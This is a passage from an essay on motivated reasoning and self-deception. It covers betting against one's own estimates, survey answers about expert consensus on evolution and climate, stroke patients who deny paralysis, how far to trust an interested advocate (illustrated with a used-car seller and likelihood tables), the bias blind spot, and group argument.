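These people had an accurate estimate and bet against it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use bets to find out what people know. Choosing the large bowl reduced their chance of winning by only one percentage point, so they could follow their feeling and lose very little. If the large bowl had only 2 red beans in 100, choosing it would reduce their chance much more, and fewer of them should do so.

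Like Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants, the fan recognises that something other than evidence has influenced him, but he and they judge that influence differently. He thinks his worry about the shirt is silly and might be glad to get rid of it. A woman who believes in free will because believing in it makes her a more responsible person thinks she is right to do so. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that people may want to keep some irrational intuitions if they see moral benefits in them, so a person who thinks an intuition is silly could come to think they are right to hold it.

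Admission is good evidence that people can distinguish what they believe from what their evidence supports, but it doesn't show that they act on the more cautious assessment. The jelly-bean players stated the right odds but followed their feeling when they chose a bowl. Cusimano and Lombrozo did not test whether people who admit they have little evidence for a belief also act more cautiously on it.

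The old claim about objectivity also still holds for many other wishes. Participants in the tipping experiment were more willing to attribute wishful thinking to other people than to themselves. Someone who keeps the wrong change because she wants the money is unlikely to say so, since people are not proud of greed.

### Answering for the experts

A person who won't admit a fact may still state it correctly when reporting someone else's view. In 2012 the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and 48 per cent said yes. When the question began with the words "according to the theory of evolution", 72 per cent said yes. About a quarter of respondents seem to have known what the theory says without endorsing it.

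Kahan (2015), in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, applied the same idea to global warming. Americans on the left and right disagree strongly about whether human activity is warming the planet. Kahan argued that asking people what they "believe" about this measures which side they are on and reveals little about what they have learned. He therefore wrote a test made up mostly of questions about what climate scientists think. One question was whether scientists believe that melting North Pole ice would raise global sea levels. They do not, because that ice is already floating.

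People on the left and right with a similar grasp of science got similar scores on this test. But when Kahan asked for their own opinion on whether humans are causing global warming, the people with the highest scores were the most politically divided. Later data posted by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also showed only small differences in knowledge between people who accept human-caused warming and people who do not.

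On the test, the two sides mostly shared a general impression of the experts' view, which is much less than a detailed understanding of climate science. Many people on both sides thought that scientists expect global warming to cause skin cancer. They seem to have learned that scientists regard warming as dangerous and guessed that any frightening consequence must be true.

A person can know exactly what experts think without agreeing with them, just as an atheist can pass an exam in Catholic doctrine. A man can treat scientists' agreement as evidence that humans are warming the planet only if he thinks they would be more likely to agree if it were true than if it were false. If he thinks they would say the same thing either way, to please whoever pays for their research, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence for him. He may be wrong about scientists, but he can report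 their view correctly and sincerely reject it. Levy and Ross made a similar objection to paying people for correct survey answers.

*Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017) maintains that telling people about a scientific consensus changes what they think, which should not happen if they keep expert opinion entirely apart from their own. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of that agreement and, according to the paper, also changed their own beliefs about the climate. Kahan disputed the second effect, and the paper cites a large replication in reply. If van der Linden and colleagues are right, at least some people had been sincerely unaware of how far scientists agree, and changed their beliefs when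 they learned more.

### Evolution at the hospital and at home

Kahan thinks that some people use the experts' view when they need it, as well as reporting it. His main example comes from interviews that Everhart and Hameed published in 2013 with physicians of Pakistani origin working in the United States. Some of these doctors rejected human evolution on religious grounds but said that evolution mattered in their medical work. On Kahan's interpretation, such a doctor has one attitude to evolution that helps him practise medicine and another that helps him live as a member of his religious community, and the doctor sees no contradiction because he never needs both for the same purpose.

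This resembles Van Leeuwen's distinction between factual belief and religious credence. It comes closer to showing a retained model than a survey answer does, because the doctor acts on what he knows. But he may not be using the claim he rejects. He can accept that bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and prescribe accordingly, while denying that humans descended from other animals. Many creationists hold both views, and the two are consistent.

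The example works better if his job requires the disputed claim itself. Suppose he expects a drug's side effects in people to resemble those in chimpanzees more than those in mice, because humans and chimpanzees have a more recent common ancestor. He is then relying on human evolution. Even so, a person can use a theory without believing it. Sailors have long navigated as if the stars were fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, because this gives the ship's correct position.

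To find out whether the doctor treats evolution as more than a convenient rule, someone would have to give him a problem that his training gives him no rule for. If he works out the answer from common descent and is willing to base a patient's treatment on it, he has a model he can reason with. The interviews recorded what doctors said about their work, so they can't show whether any of the doctors would do this.

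Kahan describes a similar case of farmers who say they do not believe in human-caused climate change but adapt their methods to a warmer climate. They too may be consistent, since a farmer who thinks the warming is natural has the same reason to plant a different crop. We can infer from his behaviour that he expects warmer weather, but not what he thinks is causing it.

### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

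Some people who have had a stroke cannot move one arm but insist that they can. This condition, called *anosognosia*, usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, which controls the left arm. If a doctor asks such a patient to clap, she may raise her right hand, stop in front of her chest and say that she has clapped. Asked why her left arm isn't moving, she may say that she is tired or that it has always been the weaker one. Her excuses sound like those of the dragon's owner, and several researchers have tested whether patients like her also know the truth.

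In one such test, reported in 2010, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues studied fourteen stroke patients with a paralysed left side, half of whom denied the paralysis. The patients heard sentences with the last word missing and had to complete each one with an unrelated word instead of the obvious one. Compared with the patients who knew they were paralysed, those in denial were slowed more by sentences about disability than by other unpleasant sentences. Six of the seven patients in denial showed this pattern. Yet when asked whether the sentences about disability applied to them, they said no. An earlier study by Nardone and colleagues found that words connected with disability distracted two patients in denial during a simple attention test.

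These delays show that disability was a sensitive subject for the patients, but they don't show what the patients believed about it. A man falsely accused of stealing might also stumble over a sentence about thieves. Doctors, nurses and relatives had presumably been telling these patients that they were paralysed, and that alone could have made the subject upsetting. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which people's skin responded to a recording of their own voice.

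The tasks patients attempt are more informative. V. S. Ramachandran offered patients who denied their paralysis a choice between a simple one-handed task for a small reward and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, for a larger one. Someone who knew her arm was paralysed would choose the one-handed task. These patients almost always chose the two-handed task, even after failing at it, so their plans matched what they said.

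Other patients have behaved more as if they had kept an accurate model of their condition. In 2010 Cocchini and colleagues described a test in which patients attempt tasks that people normally do with two hands, such as lifting a tray of glasses. Patients who expect to use both hands put their working hand on one side of the tray, while those who know they have only one working hand support it from the middle. Some patients who denied their paralysis still approached the tasks one-handed. Others admitted that they were paralysed but started the tasks as if both arms worked.

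A patient who says that both arms are fine but puts her good hand under the middle of the tray is acting on something more accurate than what she says. She may not have any belief about paralysis that she could put into words. After several days of dropping things, her movements may have adapted by practice, as people adjust their step to stiff new boots without thinking about it.

Ramachandran also found a patient who seemed to remember her paralysis. Doctors had discovered that cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the organs of balance, can briefly make the denial disappear. When Ramachandran tried this on an elderly woman, she said her arm was paralysed and had been for several days. After the effect wore off, she denied it again. Since she knew how long the paralysis had lasted, she may have been storing information about it while denying it. But she could also have worked out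 that it had happened some days earlier from being in hospital with an arm that would not move.

Neurological patients who deny a disability are a limited guide to ordinary wishful belief, mainly because their denial may have little to do with a wish. When a healthy person decides to raise her arm, her brain predicts the movement and compares the prediction with signals from the arm. On one widely discussed theory, the patient's stroke has damaged this comparison, so when she intends to move her arm, she feels that she has moved it. Her mistake would then be sincere and have nothing to do with comfort. Patients can also deny one disability while complaining about another, which is odd if they are protecting themselves from bad news in general.

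Researchers find denial of paralysis less often in people paralysed on the right side than in those paralysed on the left. Distress alone would not explain this difference, because losing the use of the right arm is at least as upsetting for most people. However, the brain damage that paralyses the right side is on the left, where it often affects language too, so some of these patients may be unable to say what they think about their arm.

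## How far to trust someone who wants the conclusion

When a stroke patient says that both her arms work but lifts a tray with her good hand under the middle, a nurse can judge by what she says or by how she lifts the tray. Healthy people also claim things they want to be true, and their listeners face a similar choice.

Suppose Omar is selling a car with brakes that squeal. He tells a buyer that the brakes are safe because his last car squealed for years and always stopped. But he no longer drives this one down the steep road to his sister's house. The buyer can ask whether Omar's claim is true, whether his reason is good, and whether he correctly predicts how the car will behave on the road.

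The answers can differ. If a mechanic finds that the squeal comes from harmless dust, Omar's claim is true and his caution about the hill is mistaken, but if the brake pads have worn through, his claim is false and his caution is sensible. His reason is poor either way, since another car's brakes are not evidence about these. A receipt for new pads would have been a good reason, even if the garage had fitted them badly and the brakes were about to fail.

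Evidence that Omar has a retained model therefore answers only the third question directly. It also helps answer the first because he knows the car well, so the buyer should take his avoidance of the hill seriously.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

The buyer would be wrong to conclude that the brakes are dangerous just because Omar wants to sell the car. Philosophers call this mistake the *genetic fallacy*, judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. A genuine receipt is equally good evidence whether it comes from Omar or a stranger. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention the chemist who saw the structure of benzene in a dream. That the idea came from a dream did not matter once he could defend the structure to his colleagues.

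But a buyer who knows little about brakes can't check everything Omar tells her. She may only be able to judge whether his argument sounds plausible. His motive then matters, because it affects how often she would hear a plausible argument for a false claim.

Suppose she starts at even odds. A neutral inquirer would produce a plausible argument that the brakes are safe 90 per cent of the time if they are, and 30 per cent of the time if they are not. A determined advocate would manage it 90 per cent of the time if they are safe and 80 per cent if they are not. Out of 100 cars, half of them safe:

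| Who is arguing | Safe cars with a plausible argument | Unsafe cars with a plausible argument | Chance that the brakes are safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral inquirer | 45 | 15 | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| Determined advocate | 45 | 40 | 45 ÷ 85 ≈ 53% |

The likelihood ratio is 3 for the inquirer and only 1.125 for the advocate, so the buyer learns much less from the advocate's argument, even if it is word for word the same. If the advocate can't produce a plausible argument, the chance that the brakes are safe falls to 5 in 15, or 33 per cent.

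dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that an advocate's argument still counts for something, because many false claims are hard to defend convincingly. A listener who finds that advocates can usually convince her of false claims needs a higher standard. The buyer could ask for a mechanic's measurement of the brake pads. If Omar could supply a good reading 80 per cent of the time when the brakes are safe and 10 per cent of the time when they are not, seeing one would raise her confidence that they are safe from 50 to 89 per cent, however badly he wants to sell.

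### Starting from the last line

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) explains why an advocate's conclusion is a poor guide to the truth. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B outbids the other owner to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, such as a blue stamp. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then works out that box B has an 85 per cent chance of containing the diamond.

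The inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs, while the arguer's depends only on which owner paid more, so no argument he adds can make his conclusion a better guide to where the diamond is.

Yudkowsky meant this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. In another of his examples, a driver whose brakes are squealing dreads the bill and may look for reasons why his car doesn't need repairs. But his safety depends on the rule that produced his conclusion, never to repair anything expensive, not on the reasons he finds afterwards.

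*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, objects that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, then look for reasoning that supports it and check that reasoning. On this view, bias enters when people stop checking too soon because they like the answer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly imagines someone who tentatively answers 65 when the unbiased answer is 45, then moves to 55 after considering the arguments. This probably describes most people better than the arguer whose conclusion is fixed from the start, so their conclusions deserve more trust than his.

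### Learning from what someone leaves out

An advocate can mislead people without saying anything false. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, with even odds on whether that side is heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

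| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
| --- | --- |
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Wanted to report three heads, and picked them at random from all the heads | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

In the first case, each head doubles the odds, giving 8 to 1. In the last case, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, which brings the odds down to 1 to 16. In the middle case, the speaker could nearly always find three heads if the coin favours heads, but could also do so 70 per cent of the time if it favours tails.

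In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky adds that a listener should become more confident with each point an advocate makes, and less confident when the advocate stops, because he has apparently run out of points. Yudkowsky also warns against using this idea to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument has probably already heard her own side's best points, so she has no reason to imagine further ones that would cancel out the argument.

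In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a seller can't gain by hiding bad news, because buyers can infer it from his silence. Suppose every car has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 10, each grade is equally common, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If buyers assume that a car with a hidden certificate is average, or 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show his certificate. The hidden grades then run only from 1 to 5 and average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs too. The average falls to 2, which brings out the 3s, and then to 1.5, which brings out the 2s. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs, so buyers can conclude that a hidden grade is a 1.

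This argument assumes that buyers know the seller has a certificate and wants a high price, and that the seller can show the certificate at no cost but cannot forge it. Buyers must also be sceptical enough to assume the worst when the seller doesn't show it, and people often are not. When Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested a simplified version in the laboratory, people in the seller's role often hid low numbers, and people in the buyer's role overestimated the hidden numbers.

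The result is also less useful against people who deceive themselves, because they may not have the missing information. If Omar has avoided the mechanic, he has no certificate to hide. A buyer who knows that some owners never have their cars inspected can't infer much from his silence, although she can ask why he never went.

### Checking what a person expects

The buyer can ask Omar to predict what a mechanic would find. A prediction is useful because people can't change it later to fit the result, but they can still explain the result away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average they failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said that they had almost been right, or had only got the timing wrong. A prediction is therefore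 a better test if both sides agree beforehand on a date and on what would count as failure. Even then, one result may not show much, since a forecaster who gives events a 70 per cent chance should be wrong about three in ten of them.

A bet makes a wrong answer cost money, and some of the Republicans who predicted in 2020 that Trump would remain president would not bet on it. But small payments are a weak test. The buyer could raise the stakes by offering Omar an extra $200 if he agrees to pay for any brake repairs this year, which would cost $600. He should accept if he thinks the chance of a repair is below one in three. If he refuses, he may expect trouble, or he may simply be unable to risk $600. If he accepts, she learns that he is confident, but he could still be wrong.

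She could also ask what would change his mind. Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist, interviewed 160 people about questions such as why prisoners return to crime, and asked how someone might show that their explanations were wrong. Many could not describe any evidence or argument that would. They may have been open to changing their minds but unable to think of an example, and someone with overwhelming evidence can reasonably say that almost nothing would persuade them. She could avoid some of this difficulty with a narrower question, such as whether Omar would now think squealing brakes are dangerous if his last car had crashed. If he says no, that car was probably never his reason. But people can be wrong about both what would persuade them and what already has.

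Considering the opposite is mainly a way to reduce bias, and it removed the bias when Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people to use it in judging studies of capital punishment. The buyer could use it to expose a double standard by asking what Omar would think of the same noise in a car he was buying. The exercise can backfire if people find it difficult. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten saw the real outcome as more predictable than did those asked for two, apparently because they took their difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Judging evidence without knowing which side it favours avoids this problem, but Omar can't do that because he already knows whose car it is.

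Finally, the buyer can watch what Omar avoids. If his brakes are good, a free inspection would help him get a higher price, so refusing one suggests that he expects a bad result. But he may be in a hurry, or suspect that her mechanic will invent faults to bring the price down. A ready excuse is only weak evidence against him, because sincere people have excuses too. Letting the mechanic examine the engine and tyres but not the brakes would be more revealing. Even that would show only that he suspects a problem, and people may openly admit such a suspicion, as most of those who avoided the test for Huntington disease did.

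### The assessor's own bias

The buyer also has a motive, since she wants the car to be cheap, and she may not notice how it influences her. People tend to see bias in others but miss it in themselves, a pattern called the *bias blind spot*. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) reviews the evidence for it. In one survey, Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, and rated themselves as less prone to each than the average American. The results were similar when students compared themselves with others in their seminar, and when travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with other passengers.

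Some of these people may have been right about themselves, though they can't all have been less biased than average. A study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning is more convincing because it compared predictions with behaviour. Students predicted how they and others would act when self-interest was involved, such as when deciding whether to buy flowers for charity. They were about right about how much self-interest would influence other students, but they underestimated its influence on themselves.

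Pronin and colleagues accept that vanity plays some part but think that introspection also misleads people. Someone who wonders whether she is biased looks into her mind, finds sensible reasons and no bias, and concludes that she is being fair. When other people report the same experience, she doesn't trust it and judges them by their interests and behaviour instead. In one experiment, students rated a lecturer's appearance and accent partly according to how likeable he was. Telling students to examine their thoughts while forming their impressions neither reduced this bias nor helped them notice it.

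The blind spot can also make people too cynical about others. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that people overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood. So an assessor can be too suspicious of Omar as well as too trusting of herself. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. To do this rationally, they would at least have to apply the same test to themselves, for example by asking what a stranger who knew their interests would expect them to conclude.

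### Philosophers who rationalise

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think philosophers, who study arguments for a living, rationalise too, perhaps more than most people. People care intensely about moral questions, experiments seldom settle them, and the arguments depend on many judgements about what seems plausible. Slight biases in these judgements add up. Suppose a philosopher considers five independent points that really leave the odds even, but treats each as favouring her view by 1.3 to 1. She will end up 79 per cent sure of her view.

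They also cite two studies in which experts did no better than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to philosophers and non-philosophers, and the order of the dilemmas affected both groups' verdicts. The philosophers were at least as likely as the others to then endorse a general principle that made their verdicts look consistent. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no more consistently with their stated moral views than other professors did. The first study is better evidence that people supply reasons after reaching a verdict, but the bias came from the order of the dilemmas rather than from a wish. Ordinary hypocrisy could explain the second study's result.

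Individual cases suggest that wanting a conclusion can shape someone's arguments for it. Kant argued that women and servants should not vote because their existence was merely "inherence". He may have wanted the conclusion first, though nobody can now check. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher May admits that his early arguments for eating meat were shaped by a wish to go on eating it without alienating his family. But Peter Singer's arguments have persuaded some philosophers that they should give away much of their money, which presumably few of them wanted to believe.

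A rationalisation can also affect later reasoning that is not itself biased. Suppose Dana has decided that she may keep the extra change. If she then sees a man called Julio keep extra change in a café, she might fairly conclude that he may keep it too. Checking that inference for bias would reveal nothing, because the mistake is in an earlier belief that she now takes for granted.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that colleagues can always tell a philosopher's good arguments from her bad ones, especially if many philosophers want the same conclusion. Her motives may therefore matter even when colleagues check her arguments. They add that refuting a rationaliser's stated reason is unlikely to change her mind. In a blog post, they also argue that when a capable colleague says a reason convinced her, this is some evidence that the reason is good. If it didn't really convince her, her listeners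 give it more weight than they should.

### Does motivated reasoning support scepticism?

Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020), argue that political motivated reasoning threatens the justification for even true beliefs. They imagine Tim, a student who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. His family respects climate science, so he believes that humans are warming the planet. If he had grown up in a family that mocked it, he would have believed the opposite. Tim has good evidence and his belief is true, but he accepts the evidence only because his family approves of it. Carter and McKenna conclude that his belief is unjustified and isn't knowledge.

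Carter and McKenna argue that Tim can reasonably defer to people who know more than he does only if he has grounds for thinking they are likely to be right, and that their sharing his values doesn't give him such grounds. In one survey of Americans, only 12 per cent of people on the right thought most scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, and only 20 per cent of people on the left thought most scientists agreed that there were safe ways to bury nuclear waste. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences had found a consensus on both. People who trust their own side will therefore be right on some questions and wrong on others.

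Another reply is that Tim does believe for good reasons. Carter and McKenna show why this may not be enough with the example of Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She rejects evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence from a Frenchman later that day. The comparison is persuasive if Tim would reject the evidence as soon as his family did. Real people are rarely so simple, and Carter and McKenna concede that the argument may not apply to them.

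Carter and McKenna's last case is Diane, who has the same upbringing as Tim but accepts climate science because the evidence seems good to her. She then reads that sophisticated people rationalise too and that introspection is unreliable, so she can't rule out that she believes out of loyalty. On some theories of knowledge, taking this possibility seriously is enough to undermine her belief, even though she has reasoned well. Carter and McKenna present this as a threat that philosophers need to answer, but they don't say that Diane should give up her belief.

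The philosopher Katia Vavova offers a more moderate rule, which is to lower one's confidence only as far as one has good independent reason to think that one is mistaken. Suppose Diane is 95 per cent sure, but allows a 30 per cent chance that loyalty has influenced her, in which case she thinks 60 per cent would be about right. A rough average is

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 per cent.

She should still believe it, but with less confidence than before. The psychology she has read about is uncertain, since later studies did not confirm Kahan's finding that skilled reasoners are more politically biased. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, re-examine how that effect is meant to arise.

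Diane can also look for evidence from people who don't share her loyalties. The physicist Richard Muller publicly doubted global temperature records and set up a project to check them, partly funded by a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. His conclusion is stronger evidence than an advocate's argument, because he probably wouldn't have reached it unless the data supported it, while an advocate would probably have argued for it anyway.

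### Arguing with other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think bias looks worse than it is because psychologists usually test people alone. They argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge the reasons others give. On their theory, people should be good at finding support for their own side and lazy about criticising it, because opponents will do that for them. When each side criticises the other, the group can reach a better answer than its members would separately.

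Some of the best evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose cards to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of students working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. In similar experiments by Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident.

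Trouche and Mercier also tested, with the choice blindness researchers Johansson and Hall, whether people are stricter with other people's arguments. Participants solved logic problems and explained their answers. Later, they were sometimes shown their own answer and argument as if they were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. People can thus recognise that an argument is bad even if they have just accepted it as their own.

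These experiments support the claim that people judge arguments better than they produce them, but they can't show why reasoning evolved. Unlike most moral and political questions, the puzzles also have answers that anyone can recognise once they are explained. The debaters at the international tournaments listened to their opponents for an hour and still leaned towards their assigned sides, though they had to defend those sides and could not concede. Courts also rely on opposed advocates. Yudkowsky considers two of them almost as useful as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between, but less useful when a question has many sides.

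A group also needs members who disagree. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from the more conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal on average and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative. Each person had heard mostly arguments for what they already thought, and few people in their group had a motive to look for flaws in those arguments.

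Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that philosophers write in dialogue with an opponent they respect and tell readers which conclusion they would rather not reach.
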